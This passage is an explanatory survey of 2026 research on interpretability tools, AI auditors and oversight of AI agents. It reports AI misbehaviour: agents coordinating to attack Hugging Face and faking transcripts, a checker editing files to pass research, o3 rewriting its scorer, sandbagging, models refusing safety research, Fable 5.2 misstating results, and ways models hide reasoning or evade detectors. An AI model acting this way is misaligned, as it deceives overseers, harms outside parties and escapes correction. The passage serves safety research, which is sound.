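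During training, the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions of the same activation. If three descriptions give squared distances of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.41, their average is 0.31. Training makes the second description more likely and the third less likely, and barely changes the first. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions at the same time.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable when both parts of the autoencoder began as exact copies of the subject model. Each part therefore first learns from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the text leading up to them. Later training penalizes the verbalizer for moving too far from this starting point.

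The verbalizer's descriptions sound like sensible English largely because it first learned to imitate Claude's summaries, so their fluency is no evidence that they are accurate. Those summaries also describe the preceding text, so this initial training helps the verbalizer paraphrase the text but doesn't help it report a hidden intention.

#### Results on Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On all three models, the descriptions of activations became more informative as training went on. For example, they could mention a user's occupation or gender when the conversation only implied it. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked their main case studies with other methods, such as changing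 the prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implied.

The results in audits are useful but modest. In the Haiku test, for example, the autoencoder helped agents, but most of their runs still failed.

An autoencoder can also help investigators find out what fine-tuning changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had an autoencoder describe the difference between a Taboo model's activations and those of the original model. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. Training the autoencoder further on such differences improved its results on models it hadn't seen. The approach could help developers, who often fine-tune a model many times, learn what each round changed.

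#### Why good reconstructions can come with false descriptions

The reward doesn't require a description to be true. It favours whatever helps the reconstructor. Suppose a conversation suggests that a user speaks Russian, and the verbalizer writes two descriptions:

| Description | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| "A Russian speaker is asking about drinks" | 0.30 |
| "A Russian speaker in Moscow is asking about drinks" | 0.24 |

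The conversation never mentioned Moscow, but the word moves the reconstruction further in a "Russian" direction, which happens to bring it closer to the original. Training would therefore reward the false detail. A reader might conclude that the model had worked out where the user lives, which would be troubling if true.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) therefore scores usefulness, confabulation and writing quality separately to see how each changes as reconstruction improves. This is better than treating low reconstruction error as a sign that an explanation is true.

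A description can also identify an activation without explaining it. It might mention the topic, language and tone of a passage, and so allow a fairly accurate reconstruction of the activation, but omit the model's plan to deceive the user. If the plan accounts for only a small part of the activation, omitting it makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate.

### Producing examples instead of explanations

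One way to reduce confabulation is to train a model to produce something that a program can check exactly. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a language model to write texts that strongly activate a chosen direction in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each of a model's layers updates in turn. Researchers traditionally search a large collection for such texts, but it may not contain a good example.

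Feng's model takes a direction as input and generates a text. The subject model then processes the text, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the direction and the activations the text produces. A similarity of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Training therefore needs no labels, and anyone can check an example by running it through the subject model and measuring the similarity again.

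Feng tested the method on Qwen3.6-27B. It recreated new activations better than a search of existing text or a natural language autoencoder did, and its texts activated 89% of the autoencoder features it had not been trained on. It identified the concept behind a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, about as well as natural language autoencoders did. It was also better than text search at finding what a hidden backdoor makes a model do.

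The examples Feng's method produces can be verified, which makes the evidence more reliable, but a person or an agent still has to interpret them. If the texts are about broken promises, the direction might represent dishonesty, disappointment or contracts. Running the texts again would not show which interpretation is right or how the model uses the direction later in its computation.

### Size is no longer the main obstacle

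Several of these results come from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, but researchers have already studied much larger ones. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders on frontier models such as Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes modifying the software that runs Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, so that it also saves activations. Goodfire could then apply standard interpretability techniques to the model in one overnight run. In 2023, Anthropic was still developing its autoencoder methods on a one-layer model with 512 neurons.

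Tools for training oracles can still fail on new model designs. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes building an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, in which three quarters of the layers that mix information between tokens use a newer design. The existing code recognised only the older design, so it added trainable weights to just a quarter of these layers, and the training error didn't fall to the usual level. The fix was simple, but a team that missed the problem might have concluded that oracles don't work well on larger models.

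Cost is a more lasting problem. Oracles and natural language autoencoders usually start as copies of the subject model, so a larger subject means a larger explainer. If each description is 100 tokens long, describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes a million tokens of output from a frontier-sized model, for a single layer. A developer could easily pay for this when investigating an incident but would struggle to do it for every conversation.

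Starting from a copy also makes it harder to tell how much the specialised training helps. An explainer built from a frontier model inherits that model's general ability, including knowledge of language and of the subjects it has to describe, so better results at larger sizes may come from that ability as well as from the training. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare explainers of different sizes on the same subject model, so they could not use only copies of that model.

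### Transluce's scaling studies

Transluce's *Research* page lists 11 reports on training models for oversight. Three from the second half of 2026 are about scale, and each deals with a task that a program can check:

| Study | Published | Task | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Exact String Elicitation* | 19 August | Find a prompt that makes a model write a particular string | Run the prompt |
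| *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models* | 20 August | Answer questions about a model's activations | Compare with the known text or behaviour |
| *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction* | 6 November | Predict how fine-tuning will change a model | Fine-tune the model and measure the change |

The oracle study applies the method to models more than 100 times larger than the Gemma models in the Taboo test. The other two look for scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size or to the data or computing power used to train it. Such laws would help Transluce, which plans to build its oversight model in stages, decide whether a larger version is worth the money.

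A common form of scaling law is error = a × N^(−b), where N is the quantity being scaled, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explainer's error rate is 40% at 1 billion parameters, 32% at 10 billion and 25.6% at 100 billion. Each tenfold increase removes a fifth of the errors, so the formula predicts 20.5% at a trillion. Testing the formula requires measuring the error of a trillion-parameter explainer, because a and b were chosen to fit the first three results.

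A curve can fit the results perfectly and still show that improvement is too slow. At this rate, cutting the error from 20.5% to 1% would take more than 13 further tenfold increases in size, and nobody could build a model that large. A curve's steepness and where it may level off therefore matter as well as its smoothness.

#### Finding a prompt for an exact string

Getting a model to produce an exact string is a convenient task to scale because success is unambiguous. It is also a small version of the problem investigators face when they worry that a model might write a certain piece of malware and want to find a prompt that makes it do so.

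Progress can look steady or sudden depending on how it is measured. A model produces a 20-token string only if it gets every token right. If each token has a 50% probability given the ones before it, the whole string appears about once in a million attempts. At 90% per token, it appears 12% of the time. A steady improvement in the average probability per token can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough when only complete strings are counted, and a scaling law is more likely to hold for the probabilities than for the count.

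Most dangerous behaviour has no exact wording. A model can encourage self-harm in countless ways, for example, and an investigator has to recognise all of them as the same problem. The prompts also need to be natural, because the easiest way to elicit a particular string is to ask the model to repeat it, which reveals nothing about how the model acts in ordinary use. In Transluce's plan for an oversight model, the reward favours natural prompts and relies on a judge to recognise the behaviour, but the judge can make errors that checking for an exact string would avoid.

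#### Predicting the effects of fine-tuning

Predicting what fine-tuning will do is closer to a decision developers face, because they would like to know whether new data will have unwanted effects before they train a model on it. Each prediction has a clear answer, but finding it requires a training run, so test cases take much more compute than they do for string elicitation.

The cases that matter most are also rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 datasets make a model unexpectedly dangerous. A predictor that always predicts "no danger" is right 99% of the time and misses every important case. A larger predictor could improve on the other 990 and produce a smooth scaling curve without getting any better at the 10. A separate curve for surprising datasets would be more useful to a developer than one for the average dataset. Transluce has been working on producing harder cases, and published *Mass Producing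 Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* two days before the scaling study.

### A 27-billion-parameter oracle on questions people care about

The best available check on what these curves mean comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*. Its researchers took the Qwen3.6-27B oracle from Transluce's scaling study, which had learned to predict behaviour and reconstruct text, and gave it five kinds of oversight question:

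- Did the model change its ethical judgement to agree with the user?
- Did it give a different answer to a harmless science question because the context was dangerous?
- Did it try to cheat on a coding task?
- Did it falsely say that it had run code, or that it was human?
- Did irrelevant information about people's values or preferences shift its numerical estimates?

The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen bad reply higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers compared the oracle with several other approaches, including an "observer", a version of the subject model trained to answer questions about its own behaviour. The last column below uses the averages to estimate what share of bad replies each method would catch if it wrongly flagged 1% of good ones, assuming that the scores for good and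 bad replies follow bell curves of equal width.

| Method | Average AUROC | Bad replies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 | 32% |
| Asking the model after fine-tuning it to be honest | 0.864 | 22% |
| A more capable outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 | 16% |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 | 12% |
| Asking the model itself | 0.776 | 11% |

The oracle did slightly better than asking the model what it had done, and slightly worse than an outside model that read the transcript without access to activations. If one reply in 1,000 were bad, an oracle this accurate would raise about 80 false alarms for every bad reply it caught.

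Some of these differences could be due to chance. The cheating test had only 40 examples, and with 20 of each kind, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.07. It also covered only one subject model, and larger oracles might do better. Still, an oracle from a scaling study had no clear advantage on the kind of question that motivates the research.

The same experiment is more encouraging about specialised training, because the observer's average performance improved steadily as its training data grew. At first, each doubling of the data added about the same amount, and a mixture of two kinds of data worked better than either alone. Unlike a curve for string elicitation, this scaling curve measures performance on oversight questions that the training did not include.

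Access to the subject model's own computation seems to have been essential. The researchers gave the observer's training data to two larger models from other families, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, which could read the transcripts but did not share the subject model's weights. Despite their greater size and the specialised data, they averaged only 0.684 and 0.647.

### What the training targets leave out

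All of these methods need training targets, and the available targets are mostly texts, behaviours and activations. People often worry about other things, such as whether a model is hiding an ability or would act differently if it had a real chance to seize power. Even a billion text-prediction examples would not give researchers a verified example of a frontier model secretly pursuing its own goal. Researchers can plant such goals in test models, but a planted goal may leave clearer traces than one that emerged by accident.

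An explainer could also become very good at predicting behaviour by learning a model's habits. If a subject model usually agrees with confident users, an explainer that has learned this can predict agreement without finding any sign of it in the activations. It would score well on ordinary conversations and keep improving with more data, but it would fail in the unusual cases where the model's reasons were different. The researchers who trained the observer raise the same doubt about their own method, because it rewarded accurate answers about visible behaviour.

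One proposed test is to change a model's internal state directly. For an activation oracle, a researcher could keep the text the same, add the pattern for a concept such as "this is a test" to the activations, and ask the oracle what the model believes about its situation. An oracle that reads activations should change its answer, while one that relies on habits should not. Researchers could repeat this with weaker and weaker patterns on larger and larger models to plot how this ability, which overseers need, scales with model size.

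## Whether people can check what the agents report

Someone has to check every finding an agent reports, so Tan regards review as the new bottleneck. If checking a finding takes a person nearly as long as producing it, a thousand agents won't give a developer many more reliable findings than a handful would. One response is to have AI do the checking too, and researchers tried this on a large scale in 2026.

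### MechEvalAgent

Tan's group published its checker, MechEvalAgent, in February 2026. It runs on Claude Code, and each piece of research it checks should come with its plan, code, data and final report, plus a guide to running the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups of yes-or-no checks. The coherence checks test whether the code carries out the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. For reproducibility, an agent that can't see the original report reruns the research, and another agent compares the results. The generalisability checks test whether the finding also holds for another model, new data or a related task.

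The team tested MechEvalAgent on 30 pieces of research. Ten were agents' attempts to replicate published findings, ten were agents' answers to open-ended questions, and ten were people's work. Over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The scoring was strict, since MechEvalAgent reviewed each piece three times and a failure in any review counted. The research agent also fixed many of the coding errors soon after making them.

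Other failures affected the results themselves. One agent, studying how a model completes acronyms, reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. Another concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit for the Mary and John sentence, although the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name, retaining −4.2% of the model's preference for the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes reach such conclusions by remembering published work.

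Three of the paper's authors reviewed the same research as MechEvalAgent, using the same checklists, with one reviewer for each piece. A review took them 2.2 hours on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took under half an hour on agents' research and about an hour on people's. The human reviewers found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others.

MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the problems that people caught. If it also caught 77% of the problems that people missed, its 51 extra finds came from a total of about 66, so roughly 15 problems were missed by both. The real number is probably higher, because people and MechEvalAgent are both likely to miss subtle problems.

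MechEvalAgent, which runs the code, agreed with the human reviewers on more than 80% of checks. Versions that could only read the report or the code agreed on about 45%, which is worse than a coin toss, because they marked too many checks as failed.

Human reviewers still caught errors that MechEvalAgent missed. One agent had reported that a neuron had an effect of +0.13 across a whole multilingual task, and a reviewer noticed that the figure came from translation alone. The reviewers made mistakes too. One criticised an agent for switching models without a reason, when the code showed that it switched only because the first model had failed to load.

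### Who checks the checker?

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the research files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also played down negative evidence and altered code it was supposed to rerun unchanged. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and tracked every change. Stricter instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

The human reviewers rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average. That is encouraging, but the reviewers had also co-written the paper. When the agent reported a problem they had missed, they read its argument before deciding whether the problem was real, so a well-written argument could have persuaded them even if it was wrong.

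Training a better checker can introduce other faults. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained agents to investigate models secretly instructed to behave unusually. They first tried two simple rewards, one for how concerning the findings were and one for a correct result. The agents learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established.

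It helped to have a judge compare pairs of investigations instead of scoring each one alone, and to give half of the training targets no secret instructions. With these changes, an auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on the team's overall measure and rarely accused a harmless model. The harmless targets worked because the researchers already knew the right answer for them. Adding another AI reviewer doesn't provide a known answer. Checking must eventually rely on a known answer, a measurement or a person's judgement.

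### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The largest practical trial of AI analysts so far followed a security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two staff members from the evaluator METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

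METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) involved about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators instead used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost roughly $400,000 in credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free.

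METR said plainly that it had "heavily delegated" its analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". The errors it caught included these:

- An agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- An early search for deception missed that the agents under investigation had learned to fake parts of their own transcripts. A later search found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, but it also missed several cases.
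- One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The analysis agent that wrote this up didn't make clear that it was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, said the first might have *overstated* the concern, because other agents had approved the submission.

In the last case, asking another AI for a second opinion made the account worse. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and reviewers that share this bias can't correct it in each other. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

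#### How the investigators guarded against errors

METR's most effective safeguards compared the agents' work with facts that the investigators could establish separately. To check whether they had all the relevant transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the transcript each came from. On their second visit, the agent traced only three of the 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI traced six in a more careful search, so the agent had missed half of them. Both results still showed that the investigators lacked the transcripts for most of the activity.

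OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, and with these the agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of six more. The extra transcripts also changed the account of what happened. Greenblatt says the team didn't learn until its third and last visit about the faked transcript entries, or about an agent that had coordinated much of the group's work.

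The transcripts also didn't record when each action took place, so the analysis agents estimated the times from moments when an attacking agent happened to look up the date. To test the estimates, METR hid known times one by one and compared them with the estimates. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds. But known times tend to come in clusters, so the test was a weak check on estimates in the long gaps between them, and one estimate was about nine hours off. METR therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes.

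A classifier couldn't reliably tell messages about faking transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer, so METR combined the two categories and made a less specific claim.

Checks like these can't establish whether a summary is fair, so the investigators had to read the evidence themselves. The agents had picked out most of the passages the investigators read, and had also written well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But the investigation would have been impossible in six days without the agents, so the realistic alternative was a much less complete account.

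#### Does the lesson apply to activations?

METR's agents analysed transcripts, not activations, so their performance is only indirect evidence about interpretability agents. Some of the difficulties should be the same, because an interpretability agent also works through more material than a person can read, decides what to leave out and can write a convincing summary of weak evidence.

Claims about activations are in one respect harder to check than quotations from a transcript, which anyone can compare with the original. Checking what an activation means requires another tool, such as a trained explainer, which may itself produce false details.

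In another respect, a claim about what an attention head does is easier to check than a claim about why 700 agents attacked a company, because interpretability researchers can experiment. METR was reconstructing past events, and OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't change one detail and see whether the model still joined the attack.

This advantage shrinks when researchers use interpretability to explain an incident, since they may not be able to recreate the conditions. Greenblatt also points out that the agents in this incident reasoned and communicated in ordinary language. If future agents do most of their reasoning in activations, investigators will have just as much material but won't be able to read it directly. Greenblatt thinks the difficulty of understanding incidents is already growing faster than AI's ability to help people understand them.

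### How often AI auditors are right

METR's investigation gives examples of errors but no error rate, because nobody has a complete list of what happened. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on MALT, a collection of transcripts that people had already labelled. METR (2025) had created MALT because it was using AI monitors and had no known answers to test them against.

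Hall and Thompson repeated METR's original tests and added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a setting where 5% of innocent transcripts raised a false alarm, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that scored its work and explained in its reasoning that the scorer would now accept every submission.

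The sandbagging cases were less natural because in most of them, researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited these instructions out of its reasoning. The test also showed that an auditor may not cooperate, since Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the transcripts when given METR's original prompt.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but can't be relied on to catch nearly every case. The arithmetic shows why. Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts, and models were sandbagging in 1,000 of them:

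| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 800 | 200 |
| Innocent | 4,950 | 94,050 |

About six out of every seven flags are false, and the auditor misses 200 real cases. The developer can still work out the overall rate. The auditor flagged 5.75% of transcripts, and (5.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) gives the correct rate of 1%.

This calculation works only if the auditor's error rates stay the same on new material. If the auditor flagged 5.5% of innocent transcripts instead of 5%, the same formula would give about 1.7%, which is two thirds too high. Using AI auditors on interpretability findings will therefore require a large set of findings that people have carefully labelled as right or wrong. The MechEvalAgent study is a start, but it covers only 30 pieces of research, with one human reviewer each.

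### Making each step visible

Another approach is to make the AI's analysis easier for people to inspect. Transluce's Docent is a tool for analysing records of agents' work, and Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) gives an example. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex had scored lower on it than the older GPT-5 Codex, by 11.4 percentage points when Transluce ran the benchmark itself. The analysis took under an hour and had three steps:

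1. Docent paired each failed run with the other model's successful run on the same task, and a language model wrote a short explanation of the failure.
2. It looked for patterns across these explanations. GPT-5.1 Codex often seemed to run out of time during long processes, such as installing software.
3. It tested this idea by counting. GPT-5.1 Codex had timed out in 49% of runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%. On tasks where neither timed out, the newer model was ahead by 7 points.

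The first two steps depend on a language model's judgement, but anyone with the data can repeat the count. However, the count doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 Codex would have won with more time. Removing the tasks with timeouts also removes many of the slowest tasks, and the newer model may be worse at those for other reasons. Rerunning the benchmark with a longer time limit would test the explanation directly.

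In June 2026 Transluce added a way to review a coding agent's analysis before most of it runs. Coding agents can misread data or pick convenient examples, and their important choices are hard to find in hundreds of lines of logs. The format described in *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) has two kinds of step. Query steps select or count data, and reading steps give the selected data to a language model, which has to cite the passages that support its answer. The user can see the data and the full prompt on a web page and approve each reading step before it starts.

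In Transluce's demonstration, Claude Code wrote a plan to look for cheating on a programming benchmark. A query step selected 200 successful runs, and GPT-5.5 then rated each one from 1 to 10 for suspicious behaviour in a reading step. A reviewer can see immediately that this plan won't find cheating in failed runs. A similar plan for interpretability research would have made the decision to use only the first 20 acronyms just as visible.

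Transluce claims that oversight answers are easy to verify, and tools like this make that more plausible, but it is still hard to spot what a summary omits. Users can also tell their coding agent to approve every step automatically, and people with hundreds of plans to review will be tempted to.

#### Tracing a label to its source

The UK's AI Security Institute released a similar tool in October 2026. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool places an agent's whole run on one timeline, uses language models to label what the agent was doing at each point, and links every label to the part of the transcript it describes. The tool also stores the prompts and replies behind each label. The team warns that without such records, AI analysis risks "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

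They tried Transect on a run in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 generated 13 million tokens while researching and writing a machine-learning paper. The judge labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have had few ideas of its own, or the judge may have missed some, because each output could have only one main label and a hypothesis might have come up in the middle of other work. Readers can follow the links back to the transcript to check.

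The judge, which was also Claude Opus 4.7, labelled every output five times and gave the same answer each time for about 82% of them. Repetition removes most random errors, since a judge that mislabels 10% of outputs at random will get the majority of five votes wrong less than 1% of the time. But repetition doesn't correct a consistent misunderstanding, such as too narrow an idea of what counts as a hypothesis. The judge would make the same mistake all five times, and the label would look completely reliable. Pilditch and colleagues say that showing the labels are right requires an outside comparison, usually with labels from human experts.

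### Three ways to check a finding

AI can take over some kinds of checking more fully than others. Suppose an interpretability agent reports that a feature represents a model's belief that it is being tested, and its evidence is that suppressing the feature raised the rate of bad behaviour from 1% to 7%.

Rerunning the experiment would show whether the agent ran it and whether the numbers are right. AI can do nearly all of this, as MechEvalAgent has shown, provided the checker can't alter the files and someone occasionally tests the checker on research with known errors. But if the experiment was badly designed, a perfect rerun will reproduce the misleading result.

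**New predictions** test whether the explanation is right. If it is, the feature should fire on a prompt that hints at a test without using the word, but not on a prompt about a school exam. An agent can write hundreds of such prompts and record its predictions, and a program can score them. The checker also needs to compare these scores with those of an agent that hasn't read the finding, because a capable model may predict well from general knowledge, just as it may remember a published circuit.

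People still have to decide which predictions would seriously test a finding. MechEvalAgent sometimes checked only whether the early layers of another model did roughly the same job, and the human reviewers thought this was too weak to show that a finding generalised. Once people have decided what counts as a serious test, AI can do most of the remaining work.

**Reviewing the question** means asking whether the finding would matter if it were true. The scenarios may have been so artificial that "bad behaviour" in them is weak evidence of how the model will act after release. Or the intervention itself may have caused the bad behaviour, a doubt that also applies to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 experiment. AI can help by suggesting alternative explanations and further controls. Transect, for instance, includes instructions that help a coding assistant spot unclear definitions and prepare questions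 for experts.

This kind of check belongs to what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, and it is the hardest to automate. Bai and colleagues say that the 20 problems only people found involved interpretation and scope. AI may still be able to do this work, and newer models may well be better at it. But developers have no large collection of well-posed and badly posed questions to test them on, so for now people need to make the final judgement. They can at least do this before the experiments start, and one review can cover thousands of runs that address the same question.

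## What happens when the studied model or its investigator may mislead

Checks on agents' findings mostly look for honest mistakes, such as misreading a number or reporting a test that the agent never ran. Two further worries concern deception, and either can arise without the other. The subject model might behave or compute differently because somebody is studying it, and the investigating model might deliberately report something false.

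### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

Both worries matter more if people can't follow what models are thinking from the text they write. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 2 December 2026 that this is getting harder. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

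凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any reasoning. For models the institute tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute didn't measure how often models do this without being told. It still finds monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

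In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that base models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can give models more control over what they write. These are imperfect measures of monitorability, but they suggest that models become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

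This is a good argument for looking at activations instead, but it doesn't mean the tools are ready. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the institute interviewed 25 experts. The report calls white-box methods a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers have started to use simple detectors in some products, while more advanced methods remain experimental.

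### A subject model that recognises the test

In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this and still behave as it normally would, so the figure alone doesn't show that the test was misleading.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's shortcut rate from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But if the result holds, an auditor who saw only the labelled version would underestimate how often Fable 5.2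 takes this shortcut without the label by about a factor of five.

Making tests more realistic helps up to a point. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a simulation of Claude Code and ran ordinary coding tasks in it. The best model they asked could tell the results from real usage only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models more easily recognised scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, because the task itself was suspicious however realistic the surroundings. An interpretability agent that writes its own prompts can likewise imitate a normal office, but a request to weaken a safety monitor will still look like a test. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the request would seem just as suspicious in real use.

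White-box access doesn't remove the problem, because activations recorded during a test come from a model that may have recognised the test. An agent could correctly explain why the model behaved well in the test and still be wrong about how it will behave after release. Activations can reveal this recognition, as they did when Anthropic used an autoencoder to study Opus 4.6. Researchers can then try to suppress it, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, though the intervention may also change other things.

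### An investigator that reports falsely

A developer can estimate how often an agent makes honest errors by testing it on questions with known answers, since honest errors occur on those questions too. A deceptive agent could answer all of them correctly and give false reports only on questions that nobody can check, so its test score would be a poor guide to its accuracy on the uncheckable questions.

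Souly and colleagues tested for something close to this. They had Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 act as research assistants inside an AI company and change, improve or monitor another model, for example by writing training data to make it less inclined to preserve itself. In some versions, the model to be changed was the assistant itself. The researchers found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged some runs, but every flag in the sample people reviewed was a false alarm.

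Refusal was a more common problem. The Opus 4.5 preview and Sonnet 4.5 often declined research that would reduce models' autonomy or feed directly into their own training. Refusals are visible, which makes them much easier to deal with than sabotage. But a developer that relies on Claude to investigate Claude could find it unwilling to help with some of the most important questions.

The lack of sabotage is encouraging but far from conclusive. Souly and colleagues note that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught. When allowed to reason, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and the Opus 4.5 preview in 17.1%. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models.

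The newer models give some cause for concern. Fable 5.2 misstated the numbers its code used, and the difference mattered. When peralice's graders marked some of its solutions as cheating, the author skimmed the model's account of its work and first suspected a bug in the graders. Fable 5.2 was describing its own work, not investigating another model, but a researcher who reads an agent's report could be misled in the same way.

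The code exposed the false account because it existed separately from the model's description of it. Transluce wants its assistant to provide runnable code, which would likewise expose an invented result but not a deliberately weak experiment.

Claims about activations need a different kind of evidence. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks a trained explainer's claims with a probe, a small classifier that detects one property in a model's activations. The check flags a claim if the probe is more than 90% confident that it is false. On an ordinary subject model, the flags were sound, but the check missed many false claims. It improved when the subject model was trained to make the relevant information easier to read. The check works only for properties that already have a probe, so an unexpected claim about a model's intentions would probably go unchecked.

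### Can the overseer stay ahead?

A commenter on Steinhardt's January 2026 argument for oversight assistants said it seemed to assume that neither the assistants nor the models they oversee were hostile, and asked what would happen if the AIs were scheming.

Steinhardt hopes that a sufficiently powerful overseer can catch a subject model that is scheming. He is somewhat reassured about the overseer itself because it can have far fewer parameters than a frontier model, and so should be less likely to develop strange properties of its own.

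The commenter was not fully persuaded. As the subject model becomes more capable, it could learn to deceive an overseer that is superhuman at grading its outputs. The danger is greatest if developers use the overseer's verdicts in training, because every verdict gives the subject model some information about what the overseer misses.

Steinhardt's point about size has weakened since then. It fits Transluce's 8-billion-parameter neuron explainer, but not the largest of its newer assistants, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, or explainers that start as copies of the subject model. The point never applied to the developers' approach, which uses frontier models as investigators.

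His other answer depends on what "sufficiently powerful" means. An overseer that is better overall than the subject model could still have one consistent blind spot, and the subject model would have many chances to find it during long training.

### Train on the verdicts or save them for audits

Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, 100 of them deceptive, and a detector flags 90 of those. The developer trains the model to avoid being flagged until the detector flags only nine. There are two ways this could have happened:

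| | Deceptive replies left | Flagged by the detector used in training | Flagged by a similar detector kept out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model became more honest | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| The model learned to avoid the detector | 100 | 9 | 90 |

The detector used in training can't distinguish these cases, but a separate one can if the model hasn't learned to avoid it too. This is why many researchers would keep their best tools for audits. But a tool reserved for audits can only reveal a fault, not remove it. The commenter also argued that oversight adds less value if developers can't train with it.

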